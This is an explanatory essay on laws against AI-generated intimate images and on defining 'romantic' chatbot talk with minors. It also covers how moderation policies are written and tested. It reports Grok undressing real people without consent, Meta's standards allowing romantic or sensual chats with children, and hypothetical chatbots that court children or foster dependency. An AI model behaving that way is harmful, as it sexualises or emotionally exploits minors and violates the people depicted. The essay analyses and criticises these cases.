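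Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X that month. It said that undressed images of people might amount to intimate image abuse or pornography, and that sexualised images of children might amount to child sexual abuse material. It did not settle whether showing someone in an ordinary bikini was enough to make an image intimate. The UK government used broader language, condemning "abhorrent non-consensual intimate images", and said its intervention had led to the function's removal.

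Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that in February the government also brought into force a law that Parliament had already passed, making it a crime to create a "purported intimate image" of someone without consent. Police no longer had to show that the creator had shared the picture or threatened to. The offence still depended on the existing definition of an intimate state, however, so it did little for a woman whose fake picture showed her in ordinary swimwear.

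The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes a new offence of making or supplying a tool that can generate purported intimate images. Whether the offence covers a tool that only produces bikini pictures will again depend on what counts as intimate.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's wording is much broader. The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which took effect on 1 August 2026, forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture. To nudify is to alter or generate a picture of an identifiable individual so that it shows an intimate part the original did not show. The result must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe the part belongs to that individual. Each unlawful use can cost the company up to $500,000.

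The law does not mention consent or make exceptions for medicine, news or art, which makes its ban easier to enforce automatically than the three definitions above. An editing service usually has both the original picture and the new one, so its software can compare them and block any edit that adds an intimate part. The law exempts only services that require a user's "technical skill", meaning substantial artistic or technical judgement by a human creator.

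Much then depends on the meaning of "intimate part". A Minnesota bill on the same subject, as introduced in the Senate, took its definition from a state law on sexual deepfakes, which lists the genitals, pubic area, anus and female nipple. The enacted version takes its definition from the state's law on sexual assault, which also lists the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, and does not limit "breast" to women. Legislators wrote that second list to describe where one person must not touch another, so when it is applied to pictures it covers even a man in swimming trunks.

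xAI sued on 27 July. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case tracker, lists two legal theories: that the law restricts speech because of its content, and that it is overbroad, meaning that it bans too much protected speech relative to its lawful uses. It does not list vagueness as a separate claim, but News From The States reports that xAI also argued that the law doesn't adequately define "intimate parts". xAI's example was an AI-generated picture that President Trump had posted of himself, the vice president, several cabinet members and an unknown woman in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. That example supports the overbreadth argument better than the complaint about definition. It is a problem for the state because "breast" so plainly includes the president's.

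The Minnesota Attorney General answered that the law is meant to stop tools from showing a body part that someone chose not to show in a particular picture. In the state's view, the law covers an edit that puts a fully dressed person in a Speedo, but not a photograph of a competitive swimmer who chose to wear one. This is a sensible account of what was wrong with the Grok pictures, and it covers the bikini edit that the other definitions miss. The state added that Minnesota's courts could still interpret "intimate part" narrowly, and that the federal court should ask the state's supreme court if the meaning was unclear.

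The state's answer on satire is less convincing. It argued that the realism test exempts parody because nobody could reasonably take parody as fact. That works for a crude cartoon, but a political joke can be photorealistic and still be clearly a joke in context. The state also pointed out that people are allowed to make such pictures with software like Photoshop, but that requires more skill, so it protects only the satirists who have it.

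Read literally, the law forbids some images even when the person shown has asked for them. Suppose a shop lets customers upload their own photographs to see how a swimsuit would look on them. A realistic preview would show a customer's inner thighs, so the law would forbid it. The state argued that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can simply take one, but a customer cannot photograph herself in a swimsuit she hasn't bought.

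Minnesota already had a narrower law on sharing private sexual images, which its supreme court upheld in 2020. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, lists the features that persuaded the court: a specific definition of the images, intentional sharing, lack of consent, a reasonable expectation of privacy and seven exemptions. Most of these depend on facts the picture doesn't show. The legislature left such facts out of the new ban, which made it simpler to enforce but removed the limits that had saved the earlier law. The state has a serious counterargument that the victim's privacy is violated as soon as the tool makes the picture, so a law about sharing comes too late.

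No court has yet decided between these arguments. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law because xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal (MPR News, 2026, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*).

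### Removal within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms that mainly host users' content to run a removal process. After a valid request, a platform must take the picture down as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements.

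The removal duty reaches further than the crime. When the person in the picture is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the picture is not a matter of public concern and that publishing it caused harm or was intended to. The removal section has neither condition, and it omits the crime's exceptions for medical education and legal proceedings. Publishing the surgeon's photograph, for example, might be lawful, yet a patient who never consented could require a platform to remove it. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) criticises the removal system because it may cover more content than the crime does.

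That result may be defensible for a patient, but the Act also gives platforms a reason to remove pictures that don't qualify. It protects them from claims if they remove a picture in good faith because its publication appeared unlawful, even if it later proves lawful. They have no equivalent protection for leaving a picture up in good faith, although the FTC can act only if a platform fails to "reasonably comply". The Act does not require a platform to hear from the uploader, and its removal section has no penalty for false requests.

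Let $p$ be the probability that a reported picture qualifies for removal, $K$ the expected cost to the platform of keeping one that does, and $R$ the cost of removing one that doesn't. Removal is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{R}{K+R}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a qualifying picture carries a 2% risk of a $50,000 penalty, so $K$ is $1,000. A wrongful removal costs the platform $5 in lost activity and complaints. The threshold is then 5/1,005, or about 0.5%, and a platform that considered only money would remove a picture even if it thought the request was 99% likely to be unfounded. If wrongful removals cost it $250 each, perhaps because uploaders could appeal and win compensation, the threshold would rise to 20%.

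These figures don't include the harm to the person in the picture, who may suffer badly from every hour of delay while other people copy it. It is reasonable to remove some doubtful pictures in order to act quickly, but the first decision doesn't have to be final. A platform could hide a reported picture at once, ask the uploader for evidence of consent, and have a person review any dispute.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 also contains a 48-hour duty. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that this duty extends to copies of the picture, and that the government can set up a secure "do not share" list that platforms would use to recognise abusive images. With such a list, victims would not have to report the same picture to each company separately. But one wrong entry could remove a lawful picture from every platform that used the list, so uploaders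 would need a way to challenge the entry itself.

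## Defining "romantic" conversation with chatbots

Washington State's legislators did not try to define romance when they passed a law on companion chatbots in March 2026. Romance has no equivalent of the list of body parts that a law on intimate images can start from. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires operators, the companies that make the chatbots available, to take reasonable measures to prevent "sexually explicit content or suggestive dialogue" with minors. They must also take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which include "mimicking romantic partnership or building romantic bonds".

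The Act defines none of these phrases, although it defines self-harm as intentional self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death". That definition settles a boundary case, because it clearly covers a girl who cuts herself without wanting to die. One more sentence could have clarified "romantic" too, for example by stating whether words of comfort count.

The Act's structure gives policy writers some help in separating romantic from sexual content. "Suggestive dialogue" appears next to sexually explicit content, so a court would probably take it to mean sexual suggestion. Romance appears in a separate list of techniques, alongside excessive praise, discouraging breaks and encouraging minors to keep things from their parents. The legislature described these techniques as causing a chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". Its findings also mention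 both emotional dependency and sexual material as risks. Washington therefore seems to have wanted to stop children growing attached to chatbots as well as to keep sexual talk away from them, and it put the two aims in different clauses.

The chatbot's reply to the girl in the hospital is probably not suggestive in this sense, and it probably doesn't mimic a romantic partnership either, since a relative could send the same words. But "I've been thinking about you all day" professes devotion and might well draw her back tomorrow. The list of techniques begins with "including", so a lawyer could argue that the reply is a manipulative technique even though the legislature didn't name it.

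### Reasonable measures, known minors and lawsuits

The duty to take reasonable measures is a standard that concerns the operator's efforts more than any single reply, so one romantic message does not necessarily put the operator in breach. A court might accept the earlier imaginary filter, which catches 900 of 1,000 violating replies, if no better filter were available, and reject it if a competitor's caught 990. But nobody can count the missed replies without first deciding which replies are romantic, so the operator still needs a definition. The reasonableness standard also does little to protect harmless replies, because the Act has no penalty for withholding them.

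Washington's Act limits what a chatbot may say if the operator "knows" that the user is a minor, or if the chatbot is "directed to minors". *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), a Future of Privacy Forum chart, points out that the Act neither defines "directed to minors" nor authorises anyone to write rules explaining it. Oregon's law covers users whom the operator "knows or has reason to believe" are minors. If a company's software estimates a 70% chance that a user is under 18, the company may not "know" that the user is a minor under Washington's law, but it probably has "reason to believe" it under Oregon's.

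Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice under its Consumer Protection Act. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that people can sue for their actual losses and a court may triple the award. Oregon lets an injured person recover at least $1,000 for each violation, but Morgan Lewis notes that the law doesn't define a violation. If every romantic reply counted, forty in one evening would cost at least $40,000. A court could instead reason that the law requires reasonable measures, so one defective filter is one violation.

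Although these penalties are civil, they fall on speech, so a court could still examine the wording of both laws strictly.

### Four ways to write the ban

The table compares Washington's wording with that of the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and two California laws. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) contains the text of the older California law, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the text of the newer one, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September.

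| | Romance and suggestion | Sexual content | Users covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington HB 2225**, from January 2027 | "Suggestive dialogue"; "mimicking romantic partnership or building romantic bonds" | "Sexually explicit content", with no definition | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors |
| **Oregon SB 1546**, from January 2027 | Statements that "simulate romantic interest or are sexual innuendo"; role-play of romance between adults and minors | Images of sexually explicit conduct, and suggesting that the minor engage in it; definition from another Oregon law | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors |
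| **California SB 243**, from January 2026 | No provision | Images of sexually explicit conduct, and "directly stating" that the minor should engage in it; definition from federal law | Known minors |
| **California SB 1119**, from July 2027 | "Expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child" | Obscene matter and sexual abuse material; definitions from other California laws | Users whose age check shows they are under 18, or everyone if the operator does not check |

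California's first law took its definition of sexually explicit conduct from a federal criminal statute, which gave companies a clear, settled list of acts to work from. But the list left out most of what parents feared. A chatbot could play a thirteen-year-old's boyfriend for months without producing a picture of a sexual act or directly telling the child to take part in one.

Oregon requires operators to prevent statements that would make a reasonable person believe they are talking to a human, and it lists simulated romantic interest among the examples. A chatbot that wrote "I'm only a program, but I'm in love with you" would be simulating romantic interest without misleading anyone about what it is. An operator could argue that Oregon allows this, especially since the same law requires regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. But a court might well decide that the legislature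 named romance because it wanted to stop it. The hospital reply raises the opposite problem. It isn't clearly romantic, but a wish to hold someone's hand implies that the speaker has a hand, which could suggest a human.

According to the ABA Journal, New Hampshire's child-endangerment law now makes it a violation for a chatbot "to facilitate, encourage, offer [or] solicit" sexually explicit conduct. Those verbs cover hints and invitations that California's "directly stating" would miss, but they still concern sex, not courtship.

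Other drafters name a relationship, as Washington does with "romantic partnership". The *Model State Law* that the advocacy group Public Citizen offers to legislators goes much further. It would keep minors away from any chatbot that simulates a personal relationship, including by presenting itself as a "friend, romantic partner, therapist, or primary source of emotional support". A labeller using this definition would not have to separate romance from friendship, because the model law bans both. But lonely children would lose friendly chatbots too. Public Citizen recognises part of this problem and advises legislators to allow a gradual withdrawal, because sudden changes to chatbots have set off mental health crises in users who depended on them.

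Some laws test for purpose or effect instead. Washington bars excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", and Oregon bars rewards given "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior". A purpose is a definite fact, like the sender's belief in *Williams*, but a classifier cannot find it in the message. The same compliment could come from a system trained to maximise time spent chatting or from one trained to encourage shy children. The evidence is in the company's design documents and training targets. Tennessee has a law aimed at training, which Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* summarises as making it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative.

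California's new law has the most useful wording of the four in the table because it specifies romantic interest "in the child". A chatbot can therefore discuss *Romeo and Juliet*, or help a boy write to a girl in his class, as long as it expresses no romantic interest in the boy. In the same list, the legislature also barred chatbots from claiming to be capable of emotion, claiming a special understanding of the child based on a unique relationship, and encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. An operator worried about the hospital reply could block it under one of these headings without deciding whether it is romantic. This makes enforcement depend less on the definition of "romantic", the hardest word, but it also makes it more likely that the girl in that exchange gets no comfort at all.

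The law also contains rules that need no judgement about language. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child's chatbot may not carry over memories of earlier conversations, each session ends after an hour, and the child can chat for at most two hours a day. The memory rule is looser for those aged 16 and 17 if the operator has suitable safeguards. Software can enforce the time limits perfectly. They are a crude way to prevent romance, since a child can still have a romantic conversation within an hour, but they make a lasting attachment less likely.

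The new law deletes California's older rules for known minors. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it would normally take effect in January 2027, but the new limits on what a chatbot may say don't begin until July. Unless another provision delays the deletion, California will have neither set of limits for those six months.

#### How many states, and what Congress might do

Trackers disagree on how many states have laws on companion chatbots. In June, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gave the number as twelve but named eleven, and Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counted the same eleven: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Public Citizen also lists Tennessee, which may be the missing twelfth. Hawaii's governor has since signed a bill, according to Gluck and Fryc's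 *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). That makes thirteen, one more than Tobey and colleagues counted in September. Adding New Hampshire's law on endangering children makes fourteen, and adding Maine's disclosure law and Utah's law on mental-health chatbots makes sixteen.

Not all of these laws mention romance. Public Citizen describes a New York law as a ban on companions for minors on social media platforms. Enforcing a ban like that requires deciding which products are companions rather than which replies are romantic.

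The KIDS Act has advanced furthest in Congress. It passed the House in June but had not passed the Senate when Gluck and Fryc updated their tracker in August. According to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a technology think tank report, the bill includes a duty to make sure that design features prevent and mitigate harm to minors. Compliance with this duty depends on a feature's effects, and its wording resembles language that judges found too vague in California's children's data law and Arkansas's Act 901. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would require age checks and bar minors from using AI companions.

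The states' definitions may survive even if Congress acts. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has asked Congress not to override state laws that protect children.

### Why romance is harder to specify than nudity

Romance often builds up over many conversations and may not show in any single message, whereas a reviewer can usually tell from one picture whether a breast is uncovered. Suppose a chatbot sends a boy 300 messages in a month. It asks whether he slept well, remembers the song he likes, tells him it saved a joke for him and says goodnight at the same time every evening. A classifier scores each message below 0.3 for romantic content, so a filter with a threshold of 0.6 blocks none of them. Someone reading the whole month's messages might reasonably say that the chatbot was courting him.

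The company could score the whole month of conversation as well as each message, but it would then have to decide what to do about a high score. No single sentence is objectionable, so it can't just remove one as it would an obscene sentence. It could reset the chatbot's memory, change its tone or warn the boy's parents, but each of these affects far more than one reply. Scoring the month also means storing and analysing a child's private conversations. California's limit on memory makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, which probably leaves room for such a filter, but the filter would still intrude on the privacy that the limit is meant to protect.

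The meaning of a message also depends on who is supposed to be speaking. "I love you, sleep tight" is ordinary from a chatbot playing a grandmother and romantic from one playing a boyfriend. The user may be playing a role too. A girl rehearsing for a school play might ask a chatbot to read Romeo while she reads Juliet. Romeo's lines express romantic interest in the person who answers them, but most adults would say that person is Juliet, not the girl. They might judge differently if she kept rehearsing with the chatbot every night after the play had closed.

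All of these laws leave adults free to have romantic conversations with chatbots, so a reply that violates the law when sent to a minor may be a feature that adults want. The person in an intimate image can often say whether she consented, but it is less clear who could say whether a conversation with a chatbot is romantic. The chatbot may have no feelings to report. A minor may believe that he and the chatbot are a couple even though the chatbot never said so, and Washington's phrase "building romantic bonds" could cover a bond that only he feels.

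Romantic talk also shares most of its vocabulary with affection, fiction and advice. A chatbot that helps a sixteen-year-old tell a classmate she likes him will produce sentences about longing and nervousness. One that explains why her boyfriend's jealousy is a warning sign will discuss love, control and perhaps sex. A filter that identifies romance by vocabulary would block both conversations, though the second might be especially valuable to her. California's law states that its list does not prohibit age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe circumstances. Washington's Act has no similar exception, so companies there must infer one.

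### Meta's content standards

In August 2025, Reuters reported that it had obtained a Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters story, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

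The document explained the limits of this permission by pairing acceptable examples with unacceptable ones. A chatbot could admire a child's looks, and one of the permitted compliments was for a shirtless eight-year-old. It could not describe a child under 13 in terms that conveyed sexual desire. Anything short of that was therefore allowed. Because the rule specified children under 13, a contractor could not tell whether the same limit protected a fourteen-year-old.

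According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The standards included a caution that they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies. A company may reasonably tolerate a clumsy reply that it would not choose, but people who label training examples have to record whether a reply is acceptable, and the caution would not have changed their labels.

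Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said those policies prohibited sexualising children. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent and said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised. The company declined to release the new version.

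Stone's answer mixes enforcement failures with policy failures. If a contractor approved a romantic reply to a child because the standards listed a similar one as acceptable, the error was in the policy, not its enforcement. Meta may well have had a stricter policy in another document, but labellers usually decide more cases by examples than by general statements, because they can compare a new reply with an example directly.

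The examples were precise enough for a classifier to learn, which made the mistake worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company tests a filter on 1,000 replies to minors. Under standards like Meta's, 50 of them are violations, and the filter catches 48, so its recall is 96%. Another 60 replies are romantic but stop short of sexual desire, so the labellers mark them as acceptable, and the filter lets them all through. Under a law that bans romantic talk with minors, there are 110 violations, and the filter has caught

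$$\frac{48}{110} \approx 44\%$$

of them. Better training on the same labels would only make the filter more faithful to the wrong line. Vague standards might have done less harm here, since some labellers left to their own judgement would have objected.

That September, US senator Markey (2025) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company added examples to the standards and who approved them. He also asked Meta to clarify its policies on "romantic" and "sensual" conversations with minors. The question about examples was more important because an example on one of 200 pages can set policy without attracting much attention, while the words "romantic" and "sensual" would have alarmed almost any senior reviewer who noticed them. Meta has since restricted access as well as wording, and ITIF reports that teenagers can now use its AI characters only if a parent approves.

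### Who should choose the words

While Washington's legislators were still considering their bill, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told them that the bill's vague definitions would make compliance "a guessing game". In *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the foundation objected to the phrases "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment". It predicted that courts would have to settle what these phrases mean through disputes over tone, context and intent, that their rulings would be inconsistent, and that companies would block harmless conversations in the meantime. It also thought the bill's unclear age provisions would lead companies either to collect more personal information or to restrict everyone.

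The Reason Foundation preferred requirements that anyone can test, such as whether a chatbot discloses that it is not human and whether the company has a plan for users who mention suicide. It proposed a defence for companies that take reasonable steps to do these things. But its draft amendment excluded violations of the paragraphs on suggestive dialogue and manipulative techniques, so the defence would not have covered the terms it complained about. The testable requirements also cannot replace those terms, because a chatbot could disclose that it is not human, refer every suicidal user to a hotline, and still tell a twelve-year-old that they were meant for each other.

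Washington's legislators left the phrases undefined, and their findings suggest why. They described chatbots as able to hold "prolonged, personalized, and emotionally adaptive conversations" and as uniquely able to imitate affection and intimacy. A chatbot that adapts to each child can behave romantically toward a child without using any phrase a legislature might list. Kennedy's point that rules are easier to evade than standards also supports leaving the phrases undefined. The Consumer Protection Act already relies on broad words such as "unfair", which courts interpret case by case.

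That is a good argument for keeping a general word in the statute, but it doesn't explain why the legislature gave companies nothing else. The legislature could have defined the clear cases and left the rest open, or let a state agency publish examples and revise them as chatbots change. Instead, a court will probably be the first to interpret "suggestive dialogue" authoritatively, in a lawsuit against a company that has spent months or years guessing what it means.

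ITIF objects more broadly, to any law restricting what chatbots can say to children. It advises legislators to give parents controls instead, because something harmful to one child may be valuable to another. Parents do know things about their children that can't be built into a filter. But a setting labelled "allow romantic conversation" still needs a classifier to enforce it, and the company still has to decide what counts as romantic.

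Technology companies have criticised these laws, but they have also tried to shape them. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported for NPR in September that they were trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Companies sometimes support a bill openly, as OpenAI did with California's new law, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. A company's support does not prove that a law is weak, and the people who build chatbots may well write more workable definitions than legislators would, but they also have an interest in what those definitions cover.

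An exemption can matter more than the definition of "romantic", because an operator whose product falls outside the law never has to apply that definition. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts bills by whether they define companion chatbots by what the system can do, how it behaves or what its developer intended. Washington's final text covers any system that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship, with some exceptions. Gluck thinks such definitions may cover tutors and general assistants. Oregon's law covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. A homework helper that flirted with a pupil but never asked an unprompted question about feelings might fall outside Oregon's law.

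The wording on age can have the same effect. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes bills in several states that carefully limit when a company must apply its rules for children. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Arizona's, which the governor vetoed in June, protected only "an account holder who is a minor". Some safety advocates pointed out that this wording would not have protected a fourteen-year-old using a free chatbot without an account, even if the company had good reason to think she was a child.

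## Writing a policy that different readers apply the same way

Companies have until January 2027 to decide what Washington's phrase "mimicking romantic partnership" means for their chatbots. Most published safety policies for AI systems define each category in a sentence or two, but two labellers or two language models can read the same sentence differently. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) instead wrote very detailed policies, including one on harassment that runs to more than 300 lines. They included each rule to settle a boundary case that would otherwise be unresolved.

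### The parts of an enforceable policy

A policy usually opens with a definition, which describes the category but seldom decides a hard case. The required elements decide more of these cases. Berlin and Swanda's harassment policy requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour such as threats or a sustained campaign. A request to write a convincing bomb threat has no real target if it identifies no victim, so it isn't harassment, though another policy may well cover it. Separate elements also make disputes easier to settle, because two labellers who disagree can check whether they differ about the target, the intent or the behaviour.

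Exclusions list things that resemble violations but don't count, such as criticism of someone's work. Willner and Chakrabarti recommended putting exclusions before inclusions, because most content falls outside any given category. They compared a policy to a series of sieves, in which content that fits an early category never reaches a later one. A narrow category should therefore come before a broader one that contains it, so that readers don't file child sexual abuse material under ordinary sexual content. Their advice was for the models of early 2024, and current models may depend less on the order of a document. But even a perfect reader needs an order of decision to know which provision takes precedence when two apply.

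Boundary rulings come next, followed by worked examples. Each example shows a conversation, the correct label and the reason for it. Without the reason, a labeller can't tell which features of the conversation determined the label, like Hart's boy in church, who couldn't tell which parts of his father's example to copy.

A policy should also state how much of a conversation to read and what readers should do if they are still unsure. Berlin and Swanda's harassment policy includes the instruction "Only flag when all required elements are unambiguously present." This accepts some missed harassment to avoid wrongful flags. A child safety policy might reasonably accept more wrongful flags to miss fewer violations.

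### A one-page policy on romantic partnership

The table sets out an invented policy for chatbots that talk to minors in Washington and shows that the state's Act determines little of it.

| Part | Text | Did the Act decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | The chatbot presents itself as the user's romantic partner, or as hoping to become one. | Partly. "Building romantic bonds" suggests that courtship counts. |
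| **What to read** | The chatbot's messages, in the light of the whole conversation. For the pattern ruling, every conversation with that user in the past 30 days. | No |
| **Required elements** | The chatbot speaks in its own voice or in a role; it addresses the user; and it claims to be the user's partner, professes romantic love or desire, or asks for the loyalty of a couple. | No |
| **Exclusions** | Advice about relationships; lines from a published work; stories in the third person; affection that a friend or relative could express. | No |
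| **Order of decision** | Send sexual content to the policy on that subject. Apply the exclusions passage by passage. Look for all three elements in what remains. Apply the pattern ruling. If still in doubt, allow. | Only the first step, because the Act deals with sexual content in a separate clause. |
| **Boundary rulings** | "I'm only a program" does not cancel a claim of partnership. A character with the user's name counts as the user. Affection loses its exclusion once the chatbot has taken a romantic role. | No |
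| **Pattern ruling** | The chatbot violates the policy if, within 30 days, it shows two of these signs on at least three days each: saying it missed the user, resenting the user's other relationships, or claiming to understand the user better than anyone else does. Affection counts here even if an exclusion covers it. | No |
| **Worked examples** | "Your girlfriend says it's time for bed": violation, because the chatbot claims to be the user's partner. "Ask him about his drawings": allowed, because it is advice. | No |

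The girlfriend example is easy to classify because all three elements are present. This is true even if the boy asked the chatbot to play the part, since the elements concern only what the chatbot does. The policy allows "I can't be your girlfriend, but I'm glad you told me" because the chatbot isn't claiming to be his partner. A filter that searched for the word "girlfriend" would treat both replies the same way.

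Suppose a fourteen-year-old asks how to talk to a boy she likes in her art class, and the chatbot suggests asking about his drawings. The first exclusion covers this answer, even if it discusses crushes at length. If the chatbot adds, "He'd be lucky. I'd ask you out myself," the exclusion still covers the advice but not the addition, which expresses a wish to date her. Readers have to apply exclusions to each passage separately, because otherwise a small amount of good advice would exempt the whole response.

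A pupil learning Juliet's part asks the chatbot to read Romeo. The policy allows this because the lines come from a published work, which anyone can check against the play. The exclusion no longer applies once the chatbot improvises. By contrast, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, OpenAI's rules bar first-person romantic role-play with users under 18 even when the request is fictional, historical or educational. GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles* describes the same rules as telling the model to avoid "immersive" romantic role-play, and a single scene of Shakespeare may not be immersive. OpenAI's approach is harder to evade because users can't get romantic role-play by calling it homework, but on ContentGrip's stricter reading it would also block the rehearsal. Washington's wording is compatible with either approach.

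Co-written romance is hard to judge. A sixteen-year-old and a chatbot take turns writing a story about two teenagers, Mia and Theo. The policy allows the chatbot to write, "Theo wished the bus would never come." If the user is playing Mia, it prohibits the chatbot from writing, as Theo, "I take your hand and tell you I've loved you since June", because the chatbot is then professing love to the user in a role. Grammatical person is a crude test, because a third-person story can be just as intimate, especially if the heroine has the user's name. A boundary ruling can cover stories that use the user's name, but a reader can apply it only if they know that name.

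The answer might also depend on age. When Vys adapted its self-harm policy for older teenagers, it reconsidered each category separately instead of relaxing them all by the same amount. A chatbot company could likewise allow first-person love stories for users aged 16 and 17 but not for 13-year-olds.

A reader can't tell from the words "Love you, good night" alone whether the message violates the policy. A friend or relative could write them, so the policy allows them unless the chatbot has already taken a romantic role with the user. If the reader still can't tell after reading the conversation, the policy allows the message by default. A company that worried more about users' attachment to the chatbot than about blocking harmless affection could instead treat unclear cases as violations. A friend or relative could also write the hospital reply, so the policy allows it if nothing romantic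 came before it.

The policy needs the pattern ruling to catch slow escalation. For example, a chatbot asks a girl about school in the first week. In the second week, it tells her on four evenings that it missed her. In the third, it complains on three days that she spends too much time with her friend Jake. Each message might pass as a friend's affection or sulking, but the third complaint completes the pattern, so the policy treats the conversation as a violation. The thresholds are arbitrary, and a company could stay under them by limiting its chatbot's complaints to two days a month. The ruling would also miss the case of the boy in the previous section, who received a month of saved jokes and punctual goodnights, because his chatbot showed none of the listed signs.

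A company can start from an existing policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of ready-made policies in March, including one on "romantic or violent roleplay". They are meant for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content according to a policy the developer supplies. OpenAI acknowledged that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, and called its policies a starting point. Companies also have to decide whom to treat as a minor. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) explained that ChatGPT would default to its under-18 settings when the company was unsure of a user's age. That default goes further than Washington's Act, whose limits apply to a general chatbot only if the operator knows the user is a minor.

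### Turning disagreements into rulings

Nobody can foresee all the rulings a policy will need. Berlin and Swanda find missing rulings by looking for cases on which language models disagree. They start by merging three documents that a moderation team typically keeps separate: the short public definition, the labellers' workbook of difficult cases, and the instructions for the classifier. These often conflict, for example over whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, so someone has to choose one answer for all three.

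Models from several companies then apply the merged policy to the same real conversations. When they disagree, an AI tool identifies the section of the policy that led to the disagreement and drafts an edit. A person decides whether to accept, change or reject the edit, and the models label the same conversations again to check that it has resolved the disagreement without causing new ones. For example, two models might disagree about a chatbot that sends a user a Valentine's card because one applies the exclusion for friendly affection and the other applies the element of professing love. The policy writer might then add a ruling that a card is friendly unless it asks the user to be the chatbot's valentine.

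Berlin and Swanda also give each conversation two labels. The intent label records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and the content label records whether harmful material appeared. Under a romance policy that used these labels, a conversation in which a boy asks a chatbot to be his girlfriend and it refuses would be labeled as having intent but no content. If the chatbot declared its love unprompted, the conversation would be labeled as having content but no intent on the boy's part. Washington's Act concerns what the chatbot does, so an operator there needs the content label. The operator might also use the intent label to measure how often its chatbot refuses such requests, although that means keeping a record of which children asked.

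#### People and models reading the same policy

Berlin and Swanda tested policies on harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. They gave the full policies to human annotators and three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and asked them to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI systems. The table shows how often a group of three was not unanimous about intent.

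| Split decisions per 1,000 conversations | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The models were more consistent than people in every category, but the harassment gap was only about two conversations out of 392. The gap on non-violent crime was far larger: people disagreed on 118 conversations and models on 33. Piracy may explain much of this gap. The policy listed it as a crime, yet three of the four annotators did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, and there were about a hundred similar requests. If the annotator who did flag them was among the three whose labels Berlin and Swanda compared, most of the 118 disagreements could come from that misreading.

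This supports their view that people rely on intuition instead of a long text. It also suggests that a short reminder about piracy might have closed much of the gap. Berlin and Swanda reply that policies change too often to retrain every labeller after each revision, whereas a model reads the latest version every time.

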